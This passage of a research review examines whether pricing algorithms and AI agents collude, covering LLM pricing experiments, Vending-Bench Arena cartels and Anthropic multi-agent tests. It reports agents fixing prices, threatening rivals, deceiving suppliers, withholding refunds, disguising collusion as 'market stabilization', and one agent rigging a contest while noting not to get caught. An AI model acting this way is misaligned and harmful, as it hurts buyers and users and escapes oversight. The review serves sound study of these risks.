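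California and New York both passed laws on pricing software in October 2025. California's Assembly Bill 325 covers pricing algorithms that two or more firms use and that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing another firm to adopt the algorithm's prices, and it makes lawsuits over these violations easier to start. New York's law prohibits landlords from setting rents with software that coordinates prices among them. Both laws mainly address shared software, so they offer little protection against separate programs that learn to keep prices high.

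UK law also requires an agreement or common understanding between businesses. But the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can investigate a whole market and order changes, including the sale of parts of a business, without proving that anyone broke the law. According to the Mondaq summary, the CMA warned in a recent blog post that AI systems told to maximise profit might learn to coordinate. It also said, in a paper on AI agents, that interactions between competing businesses' agents could weaken competition, which the summary calls "agentic collusion".

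## Do language models told to maximise profit keep prices high?

Q-learning programs need long training before they charge high prices. A large language model has already learned from a huge amount of text, so a firm can use it to set prices at once. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) mentions that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted pricing tools built on generative AI.

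### GPT-4 in the two-seller market

Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024 with GPT-4, which had done best of the models they tested as monopolists. GPT-4 is now an old model, but most later studies copied the experiment's design. Two copies of the model competed for 300 rounds in the same market set-up used for the Q-learning programs. In each round, each copy received a prompt with its goal, its unit cost, some text to discourage absurdly high prices, and up to 100 rounds of history showing both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit. The prompt also included the plans and insights it had written in the previous round, because the model has no memory between calls. Each copy then explained its reasoning, wrote new notes and set a price.

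The prompt left out the demand formula and the fact that the competitor was a program, and the sellers could not exchange messages. The economists multiplied all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, because a language model might treat $1.50 and $15 differently.

The experiment compared two versions of the prompt, both of which gave long-run profit as the top priority. The first repeated this priority and warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and stated that a seller who charges less than its competitor usually sells more. Over 21 runs with each version, both led to prices and profits above the Nash level. The first version led to much higher prices than the second, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level.

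When the economists asked the models with the profit-focused prompt whether undercutting usually increases sales, they consistently answered yes, so a lack of information doesn't explain their pricing. The two prompts differed in emphasis, and it is hard to see how a regulator could police such prompts, since any firm might tell its software not to undermine profitability.

### Fear of price wars

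Fish and colleagues think the models kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. The researchers split the models' written plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one, and about 60% of the 221 came from runs with the profit-focused prompt.

To test whether worrying about price wars affects prices, the researchers rewound each session to an early round and replaced one seller's notes with a single sentence about avoiding them. The seller then charged substantially more than before. This is good evidence that the model acts on its notes, but weaker evidence that it fears retaliation, because the planted sentences also told it to avoid "drastic drops" in price or constant undercutting. A model following this advice would charge more whether or not it expected its rival to respond. Price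 wars also appear in only 0.3% of the original sentences, although the models may have expressed the same worry in other words.

The economists also found that each seller's price tended to follow its rival's earlier prices up and down, with the effect fading over several rounds. They interpreted this as a reward-punishment scheme. But a seller maximising only its current profit would also partly match its rival's price changes, because in this market the most profitable price falls when the rival's price falls. Tran and Yu ran a similar analysis on a smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, which they had told to care only about the current round. They found the same kind of correlation, even though a seller with that goal has no reason to punish its rival.

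### Sellers with different goals and data

Real competitors may differ in what they tell their software to do and what data they give it. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested these differences one at a time in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Their sellers ran an open model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), built to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The prompt set the discount factor at 0.95 for patient sellers and 0 for impatient ones, for which only the current round mattered. Each price in the table is an average over ten runs.

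| Sellers | Average price | Above the Nash price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two impatient sellers | 1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient sellers | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| One can't see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One is a Q-learning program with a fixed table | 1.51 | 2% |
| One is a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| One runs a model with 14 billion parameters | 1.78 | 21% |

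Keppo and colleagues had predicted the effects of patience and data from the theory of repeated games. Let D be a seller's profit in the round when it undercuts, C its profit when both keep the high price, N the Nash profit and ρ the probability that the rival notices the cut. If the sellers return to the Nash price for good once someone notices, undercutting doesn't pay as long as

δ ≥ (D − C) / [(D − C) + ρ × (C − N)]

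The less likely a rival is to notice a price cut, the more patient a seller must be to resist undercutting. At the monopoly price, a seller earns 0.412 if it undercuts its rival (D) and 0.337 if both keep the price high (C), compared with 0.223 if they compete (N). The minimum discount factor needed to sustain that price is then 0.40 if the rival notices every cut and 0.87 if it notices one in ten. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 could therefore have sustained the monopoly price even with very poor price data. Even a seller with no price data would easily notice being undercut, because its own profit would fall from 0.337 to 0.200.

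The theory correctly predicts that prices fall but doesn't explain why they fell so far. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the seller without data cautiously settled on 1.60 and ignored its rival's attempts to raise prices. The better-informed seller then settled on 1.55, close to the most profitable response to that price. The first seller's caution seems to have kept prices low in this run, and there is no sign that a threat had failed.

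The Q-learning result may have arisen because the program faced an unfamiliar competitor, not because that competitor was a different type of algorithm. Keppo and colleagues had trained the program against another Q-learner, and such programs also lose most of their extra profit when they meet unfamiliar Q-learners. This explanation is simpler than theirs, which is that the program couldn't interpret the language model's cooperative signals.

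They also increased the number of sellers, and reported prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level with three, four and five patient sellers. These percentages compare every market with the Nash price for two sellers. The Nash price falls as more sellers enter, and the demand formula gives a different picture when each market has its own benchmark:

| Sellers | Average price | Nash price for that number | Above that Nash price |
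| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

More competition still helps buyers once there are more than three sellers. But five sellers kept prices well above the Nash level without ever meeting the experiment's definition of sustained collusion. That definition requires prices to stay within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, so it measures agreement between the sellers more than how much buyers pay. The five-seller figure is the lowest price in the final round, so the average buyer probably paid more.

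### Markets that mix models from different companies

Lee used four sellers and a mix of inexpensive Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek models, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. Each market ran 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. With four sellers, the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

| Market | Average price | Profit index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four Claude sellers | 1.91 | 0.79 |
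| Four Gemini sellers | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek sellers | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT sellers | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

The GPT sellers have a negative profit index because prices in most of their markets rose so far above the monopoly price that many buyers stopped buying. Anyone who looked only at profit would mistake these markets for competitive ones.

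The models' opening prices had a large effect on where prices ended up. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both far above the monopoly price. The sellers then cut their prices for about 30 rounds. After that, Gemini and Claude nearly stopped adjusting, so prices often stayed where they were. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, prices froze at 3.00, where each firm earned less than half the Nash profit. The models' notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

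Retaliation doesn't seem to keep these prices high. After round 30, Gemini sellers that had just been undercut lowered their prices in the next round only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers did so 18% of the time.

When two Gemini sellers shared a market with two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The lower price gave DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. Across all the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini, which did the most to raise prices, thus earned less than DeepSeek and Claude, which undercut it. Lee points out that this complicates liability, because an investigator who looks for the firm that led prices up will find one that gained relatively little.

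Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage competitors to use different algorithms. But Lee found no significant difference overall between mixed markets (average profit index 0.31) and uniform ones (0.40), and concludes that the effect of mixing models depends on which ones are used.

Their results conflict less than their conclusions. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, prices fell when sellers differed in their goals, data or type of program, but hardly changed when only the size of the language model differed. In Lee's markets, where the models came from different companies, pairing Gemini with DeepSeek raised the profit index by 0.25 compared with the average of their single-model markets, while pairing Claude with DeepSeek lowered it by 0.19. These two-model results are tentative, because none remains statistically significant after a correction for testing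 several markets at once. The best evidence for diversity also comes from Lee, since profits fell almost to the Nash level when all four sellers used different models. But one of those sellers used GPT, which kept most of the markets it appeared in from settling. Without a market of three different models that leaves GPT out, we can't tell whether diversity or GPT restored competition.

### Telling models not to collude

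A firm could also tell its model not to collude. Keppo and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini, a closed model from 2025, in five runs for each condition. Without the instruction, two patient sellers charged an average of 2.31, well above the two-seller monopoly price of 1.925. If both charged 2.31, each would earn about 0.24 a round, barely more than the Nash profit of 0.223. When one seller was impatient, the average price fell to 2.00. If both charged 2.00, each would earn about 0.33, nearly the full monopoly profit. The difference in patience therefore lowered prices for buyers but brought the sellers' profits closer to those of a cartel.

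When two patient sellers were told not to collude, their average price fell to 1.04, just above cost. Sellers with unequal data ended up at 1.44, near the Nash price of 1.47. At 1.04, each seller would earn about 0.02 a round, a tenth of the Nash profit. A firm can charge the Nash price without colluding, so it would have a strong incentive to drop or soften the instruction. Keppo and colleagues add that a regulator would struggle to verify which prompt a firm uses.

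GPT-5-mini may also handle competition rather crudely, as it seems to price near cost whenever its prompt steers it away from cooperation. Two GPT-5-mini sellers with only the current round's profit as their goal charged about 1.05 even without the instruction, although each could have earned more in that round by charging more.

Telling models not to collude doesn't always work. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) that put GPT-5 Mini, Grok and Gemini models in a market where firms choose quantities. Banning collusion in the prompt didn't reduce it, but an external enforcement mechanism did. Firms in that market collude by dividing up two products, each withdrawing from the one its rival makes more cheaply. A model might treat this as sensible specialisation and not apply the ban to it.

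### Forcing one seller to cheat

A high price could come from a habit, such as always opening at 3.00, or from an expectation that rivals will punish a cut. To tell these apart, Tran and Yu used the same audit as for the Q-learners. They paused a running market, copied everything in it, including each seller's history and notes, and forced a one-round price cut in one of the copies.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the audit forces one down to 1.63. If its rival charges 1.63 in the next round, but 1.81 in the copy without the cut, the rival has matched the cut in full and scores 1. As before, the response counts as punishment if it exceeds the 0.29 to 0.44 expected from a seller that maximises only its current profit, and if the forced cut doesn't pay.

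Language models answer partly at random, so the answers of two copies could diverge even if neither cheated. To limit this, the audit gives both copies the same random numbers. In trials without a forced cut, the copies' answers matched in 94–98% of calls when the researchers ran the model themselves, but in only 23–45% of calls to OpenAI's service. The lower match rate makes the OpenAI results noisier but doesn't bias them.

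Another test is to change the currency so that all costs and prices are ten times larger. A seller that works out the best price should then charge ten times as much, and its collusion index should stay the same. A seller that always adds 0.50 to its cost will charge 1.50 when its cost is 1, close to the Nash price of 1.47. When its cost is 10, it will charge 10.50, while the Nash price is 14.73, so its collusion index will drop from 0.06 to −0.94. An index that changes with the currency is a sign that the seller is following a rule of thumb, but a steady index doesn't prove that it isn't.

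Tran and Yu also checked that the audit can detect punishment. When they told a model to hold the monopoly price and respond to any price cut with one round at the Nash price, the audit measured a response far above the baseline. As an opposite control, they audited sellers whose objective covered only the current round.

Most language models given only a prompt followed rules of thumb. With Tran and Yu's own prompt, six open models had price indices between 0.26 and 2.02, and changing the currency shifted nearly all of these indices. Only one of the nine prompted pricing agents, GPT-5.2, punished price cuts.

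None of the prompted models punished rivals for deviating in the Kyle trading market. Models without reasoning barely adjusted their orders to the amount of noise trading, although informed traders should trade more when there is more noise to hide their orders. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, therefore had a collusion index of −5.10 in a market with little noise and 1.37 in one with a lot. A researcher who tested only the noisier market could have mistaken this behaviour for collusion. GPT-5.5 with reasoning stayed close to the Nash level in both markets.

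### What training teaches small models

A firm could also train a language model directly on profit. Tran and Yu did this, mostly with Qwen3-0.6B, which has only 0.6 billion parameters. They ran eight sessions of the market at a time, compared the profit that followed each action, and made the actions that did better than the group average more likely. Before training, the model charged far more than the monopoly price and earned only 13% of the Nash profit.

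The researchers trained it against three kinds of rival, then paired the trained model with a copy of itself:

| Rival in training | Price against its own copy | Profit, relative to Nash | Response to a 10% cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| A program that copies its last price | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| A program that undercuts it | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 |

In self-play, the model learned to set its price at its cost plus 0.50, whatever its rival charged. Its copies never systematically undercut it, so training didn't reward it for responding to the other price.

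Against a program that copied its last price, the model learned to keep its price high, because the program matched every cut a round later, which reduced the model's profit. The program never cut first, so the model did not learn to retaliate against a rival's cut by lowering its own price.

The undercutting program priced 10–25% below the monopoly price in about half of all rounds. It would stop undercutting for ten rounds if the model started a costly price war. The model learned to match each cut but never learned to start a price war.

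The last two rows have almost the same prices and profits, but the sellers would respond differently to a rival that cut its price. When both sellers charge 2.00, each earns 0.333 a round. If one cuts its price to 1.80, it earns 0.421 in that round. A model that trained against the copying program stays at 2.00, so the rival gains 0.088 and loses nothing afterwards. A model that trained against the undercutting program charges 1.80 in the next round. If the rival has returned to 2.00 by then, it earns only 0.237 and loses slightly more than it gained. This difference doesn't show up in the prices and profits because neither seller cuts its price unless someone forces it to.

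The difference matters for regulators and competitors. A newcomer could profitably undercut the first pair, and the high price might not last, but the second pair would resist a large cut even though nobody trained them to collude. Two firms could end up with a pair like the second just by deploying the same model after training it to handle an aggressive competitor.

However, this enforcement is weak. Cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, and the 10% cut lost money in only four of nine training runs, and only narrowly in two of those. In two other runs, the copies started a price war among themselves.

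The model never learned to deter the undercutting program because it rarely responded to a cut with a price war, doing so only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities in each run. The training method can't reward an action that doesn't occur. Matching the rival's price was easier because that price was already in the prompt. When Tran and Yu forced a price war into one in ten responses during training, the model learned the strategy, but mostly used it in situations like those where they had forced it. Q-learning programs, which try every price, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs, though they needed 30 times as much experience.

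### Whether written reasoning gives collusion away

Language models write out their reasoning, so a regulator might hope to find evidence of collusion in it. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026; a different Lee from the one who mixed models) tested nine models with two sellers and eight of them with three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest profit index, at 0.98 with two sellers and 0.36 with three. GPT-5 scored 0.56 and 0.27, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.37 and 0.19. Nearly all the small open models earned less than the Nash profit, and Llama-3.1 8B sold at a loss.

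Lee and Park compared what each model claimed to be reacting to with what predicted its behaviour. For two sellers, they had another language model list every causal claim in the reasoning, such as that the rival's price affected the seller's own. They then used statistical tests to find which of these links appeared in the market data. GPT-5's reasoning matched its behaviour best, scoring 0.94 out of 1, but the model still kept prices high. Sonnet 4.5, the most collusive model, scored 0.68. Across the nine models, the accuracy of the reasoning was not significantly related to the profit index, though nine models are too few to rule out a relationship.

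They also checked whether a model's stated intentions matched its prices. The match was closest for the Claude models, which wrote about cooperating and then priced cooperatively. Lee and Park conclude that regulators can't rely on written reasoning alone. That seems right, but their results also suggest that a monitor could have caught the Claude models by looking for cooperative intent in their reasoning.

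What a model writes about pricing doesn't always match what it does. Tran and Yu found that some open models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. In Lee's markets, DeepSeek mentioned price wars in 53% of its notes and Claude in only 4%, yet Claude kept prices much higher. DeepSeek may have written about price wars because it was often engaged in them. An investigator who counted such phrases would suspect DeepSeek, the more competitive model.

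### How much applies to current models

Two of the studies tested GPT-5.2 in the two-seller market, with mixed results. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues report that their main results still hold with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. Tran and Yu used the same setting and the profit-focused prompt, but only two of their eight sessions reached cartel-like prices. The average profit was 14% above the Nash level, which isn't statistically significant with so few sessions. Tran and Yu also ran fewer rounds than the 300 in the original experiment, and prices in two sessions were still falling at round 100.

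The audit does show that GPT-5.2 can punish price cuts. It matched a 10% cut almost exactly, with a response of 1.01, compared with 0.37 for a seller interested only in current profit. It stopped doing so when told to care only about the current round, so the response seems to depend on its long-term goal. However, its profits varied too much to establish that the forced cut lost money, so the conclusion that it punishes rests on the size of its response.

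The results for GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore show fairly clearly that recent commercial models can keep prices above the Nash level without communicating or being instructed to keep prices high. It is much less clear how reliably they do this, or whether they avoid undercutting because rivals might retaliate.

Most of the more detailed findings come from weaker models. The planted-notes experiment used GPT-4, the main tests of patience and data used a 32-billion-parameter model, and the mixed markets used cheap models with little or no reasoning. The training results come from models with at most 4 billion parameters. Tran and Yu caution that larger models or longer training might produce strategies that didn't appear in their experiments, although untrained models of up to 32 billion parameters didn't try the price war any more often.

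## Do AI agents that can communicate collude, in markets and elsewhere?

The language models in the previous section could see each other's prices but couldn't send messages. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, can often message each other. *Multi Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes groups of advanced agents as still fairly rare, but already responsible for tasks such as trading million-dollar assets.

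*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, compared sellers that could talk with sellers that couldn't. Researchers put three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, which normally assumes that sellers offer the same product and buyers choose the cheapest. Every agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one of them warned the others that a price war would only cut everyone's margin, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

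When the researchers removed all direct channels, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices are weak evidence of it, because sellers with the same costs who competed fiercely would also end up charging the same price, just above 10. Stronger evidence would be matched prices well above 10, but the post doesn't report the prices. The price floors are better evidence than the matching, because sellers who meant to compete would have no use for them.

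### Vending machines at the same location

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, has published the longest series of such experiments. Its Vending-Bench 2 test gives a model $500, a vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate, set prices and answer complaints, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages per run, according to TechFeed.

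In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location and can email each other, trade goods and send money. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option, so undercutting is profitable. Andon warns of price wars in its description of the Arena, which Futurism quotes.

Claude Opus 4.6 looked for a way to avoid them. Inc. reproduces an email in which the model told a rival that it was already coordinating with GPT-5.2, and proposed prices of $2.50 for soda, chips and candy and $3.00 for water. According to the unofficial site Claude World, the model recruited all three of its competitors.

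| Round in 2026 | Models | Arena runs | Price-fixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 | Not given | Opus 4.6 organised a cartel |
| May | Opus 4.8, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Not given | Opus 4.8 joined cartels, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| June | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, GPT-5.5 never did |
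| July | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six runs |
| September | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | None |

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a model that had largely stopped lying to suppliers but still fixed prices. In one case, Opus 4.8 accepted a rival's proposal, raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34% and later noted that the collusion had "held perfectly". It also often threatened other sellers with a price war if they abandoned the agreed price. In one message, it asked a seller that had cut its prices to restore them, warning that it and an ally had deeper reserves.

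That is a reward-punishment scheme stated in plain words. The Q-learning programs described earlier needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to arrive at anything similar, and economists still disagree about whether they did. But a threat in an email doesn't prove that the model would carry it out, or that doing so would make a price cut unprofitable. To settle that, researchers would have to force a price cut, as Tran and Yu did in their audit.

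Fable 5, a later Claude model, tried to collude more often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds 24 runs of other business simulations to the five in the Arena. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten, so the difference is only suggestive. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, and the share of its emails that were about coordination was more than twice as large.

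Starting the cartels didn't help Fable 5 win. It finished behind GPT-5.5, which turned down every invitation, and Opus 4.8. Starting collusion didn't help Gemini win in Lee's markets without messages either.

### Agreements that lasted a day

A price floor can easily fail, as one did in the July round. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when the wholesale price was $1.50. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 also charged $2.14. Sol then complained to the simulation's management and demanded that Opus 5 be fined or disqualified.

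Suppose, for simplicity, that the three sellers have 30 customers a day between them and that customers always choose the cheapest bottle. At $2.15, each seller sells 10 bottles and earns $6.50. If only one seller cuts its price to $2.14, it sells all 30 bottles and earns $19.20, a gain of $12.70 for that day. If the others then match the new price, each seller goes back to selling 10 bottles and earns $6.40. The cheat now earns 10 cents a day less than under the original agreement, so it would take 127 days for the loss to cancel the gain. If the others instead dropped to the wholesale price for two days, the cheat would lose $13.00, which is 30 cents more than it gained.

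Matching a one-cent cut is therefore almost no punishment, which may partly explain why the July agreements broke so often. Across the six runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 also tried stronger methods. It sold goods wholesale to its competitors, offered discounts only to those who kept to the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. Fable 5 had planned something similar to turn a competitor into a dependent customer. Agents that can trade and negotiate have more ways to hold a cartel together than programs that can only change a price.

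The final balances suggest that the July cartels achieved little. Press coverage sometimes blurs this point. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) presents Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 as the result of competitive play, but the leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page lists it as the average of five single-player runs. In the Arena, Opus 5 ended with much less:

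| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 (July) | $11,182 | about $7,000 | −37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | $9,619 | about $7,400 | −23% |
| GPT-6 Sol (September) | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 (September) | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Opus 5.5 (September) | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

A model that runs the only machine has no competitor to undercut it, so its balance roughly approximates monopoly profit. A successful cartel should bring the Arena balances closer to that level. But the two July sellers in the table, which had cartels, earned 30% less on average in the Arena than alone, while the three September sellers, which had none, earned 21% less. The comparison is crude because the models differ and their balances also depend on supplier costs and refunds. Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 across its six Arena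 runs and Sol refunded $655, yet Sol still won.

In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion but reported that all three models deceived suppliers, so the absence of cartels doesn't seem to reflect a general improvement in honesty. The result also rests on only four games. A group that formed cartels in a third of its games, as often as Opus 4.8 did in the extra simulations, would form none in four games about 20% of the time. Since Andon replaced every model between July and September, the change can't be traced to any one of them.

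### How far to trust the simulations

The models often detect that they are in a simulation, and some cite this to excuse misconduct. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway". A model might therefore fix prices in a simulation, where nobody gets hurt, even if it would never do so in a real shop.

Awareness can also have the opposite effect. Opus 4.8 turned down one proposal because collusion was "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs thinks it declined unethical actions out of fear of consequences rather than on principle. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had explained its refusals in terms of ethics and integrity. If a model behaves well because it suspects the simulation will punish misconduct, the test understates how badly the model would behave in a real market with weak supervision. So it isn't clear which way the artificial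 setting biases the results.

Fable 5's reasoning makes it harder to dismiss the cartels as harmless play. In one run, it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in that run, it considered proposing a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". A model that had treated the exercise as a game would have had no need to disguise such an agreement. According to Inc. Russia, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told reporters that people can usually tell a game from real life, but that nobody has yet shown that current models can.

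Critics also point to Andon's instructions, which, according to TechRepublic, told each model to make more money than the others. This might encourage ruthless behaviour, but it should make a lasting cartel less attractive. If a price agreement earns all three sellers an extra $1,000 each, none of them gets ahead of the others. A seller that cares only about its rank gains from an agreement mainly by breaking it, or by joining one rival against another. Andon's goal may therefore explain some of the betrayals in July. A company would normally tell its agent to maximise profit, which gives the agent more reason to stick to a cartel agreement. The agents in Anthropic's pricing game had that goal and agreed on price floors within three rounds.

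In a Harvard Business School study, Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung asked AI agents to run a simulated vending business and maximise its profit for a year (Harvard Gazette, 2026). They did not tell the agents to cut legal or ethical corners, or forbid them to. The agents still engaged in a wide range of misconduct, including withholding refunds and colluding on prices. Soltes described the misconduct as deliberate.

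The design addresses the complaint that researchers ask for bad behaviour and then report it. It does not show what the same agents would do if someone prohibited that behaviour, as most companies would. Such instructions work for some models and fail for others, as the previous section described. The word "deliberate" fits Fable 5, which named the offence before committing it. But models' written reasoning doesn't always match what they do, so it can't prove intention by itself.

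The experiments show that several recent models will propose or accept explicit price-fixing when they have a profit goal and can write to each other. The evidence that such cartels last or that buyers pay more is much weaker. Explicit agreements should at least be easier for courts to handle than silent coordination, because the emails record what the sellers agreed.

### The conditions that favour collusion

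Economists expect collusion when the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do, resemble each other and share the gains, and when nobody outside the group punishes them. None of these conditions involves prices, so in principle they could also apply to agents that write software or share a computer system. Some of these conditions can be checked using Anthropic's other experiments.

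Repeated interaction makes cooperation easier but doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic had agents play an iterated prisoner's dilemma with communication. In each round, an agent gains by defecting, as a firm gains by undercutting its rivals, but all do worse if everyone defects. The agents could talk and had many rounds to build trust, yet they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which ruined their rewards. One possible explanation is that they knew which round was the last, when retaliation is no longer possible, but Anthropic's post doesn't state whether they did.

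That game also suggests that similar agents don't always collude more easily. Copies of one model often make the same choice. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents working on a game independently gave a code branch the same name. This similarity makes collusion easier if one copy can predict that the others will hold a high price, but if their shared strategy is to defect, they all defect.

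Agents that can communicate also don't need to be similar to collude, since a language model can explain a price floor to an unfamiliar agent in a sentence. Opus 4.6 coordinated with models from Google and OpenAI, and the July agreements included models from three companies. This is a large change from the Q-learning programs, whose high prices mostly disappeared when they were paired with an unfamiliar partner.

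Seeing what others do has clearer effects in markets than elsewhere. Anthropic's agents used the public listings board to match prices, and Keppo and colleagues found lower prices when one seller couldn't see its rival's past prices. Outside markets, observing an action may not reveal the reason for it. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same software to rewrite, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model it tested, the copies could see what the others did but not why, and they soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them.

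Many of these conflicts ended once the agents worked out that the others had contradictory instructions. Each model went through 120 episodes. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of them, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. Only one language could win, so the truces seem to count against the idea that agents coordinate only when they share the gains. But all three agents gained from ending the fight, which may have been enough for them to coordinate.

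The evidence on outside enforcement is mostly indirect. Management in the Arena sent the same automatic reply to every complaint and never intervened, and Opus 5 once ignored requests for refunds, reasoning that there was no clear penalty. Before agreeing to one cartel, Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it, and went ahead because the rules didn't seem to forbid price coordination. These transcripts suggest that the prospect of punishment affects how agents behave. The experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also suggests this, since external enforcement reduced collusion after a ban in the prompt had failed. Andon could test the effect directly by letting management fine cartels in half of the runs.

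### When coordination is harmful

In a pricing game, researchers can judge collusion by comparing prices with the Nash price, and the buyers are the obvious victims. Other kinds of work often have no such benchmark or obvious victim, and people who deploy a group of agents usually want them to coordinate.

Anthropic asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings, built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (pieces of text that a model processes), while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. The group therefore found 9.9 flaws per million tokens, compared with 3.2 for the separate agents. But about half of the flaws the group found were in parts of the code where the separate agents had not been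 told to look. Without those, Anthropic considers the two methods roughly equal. The group and the separate agents found only 12 of the same flaws, so the group mainly added flaws that separate agents would have missed.

These agents divided up the work of looking for software flaws, which is good organisation among colleagues. In the pricing game, the agent that warned against a price war also offered to coordinate "who covers which niches". Because the agents there were competing sellers, this was an offer to divide the market, a classic form of cartel behaviour. Someone who read only the messages could not tell which plan was harmful without knowing whom the agents worked for and who would be harmed.

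Too little coordination can also do damage. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. An agreement to take turns would have helped everyone, including the people waiting for the results.

Instead of using the Nash price as a baseline, researchers could run the same agents with and without a communication channel. The difference would show what communication changed, but someone would still have to judge whether the change was good, since less competition meant higher prices in the pricing game but would have meant more finished work in the job queue. The comparison can also miss coordination that needs no messages, such as matching public prices.

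Agents that agree can appear to be coordinating when they are not. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups had no reason to favour the wrong option, but their members either failed to share what they knew or gave way to the apparent consensus.

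The reverse case is harder to judge. In several episodes of the software conflict, Mythos 5 agents stopped fighting and held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to get caught. It won, and the other two gave up on the task their users had set them.

No prices rose, and the contest was better than continued sabotage. The three instructions were incompatible, so at least two users would be disappointed whatever happened. But the agents decided which users would lose without consulting them, under rules that one agent had skewed. In other episodes, the agents cleaned up the damage, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. They were coordinating then too, but the users would have had far less reason to object.

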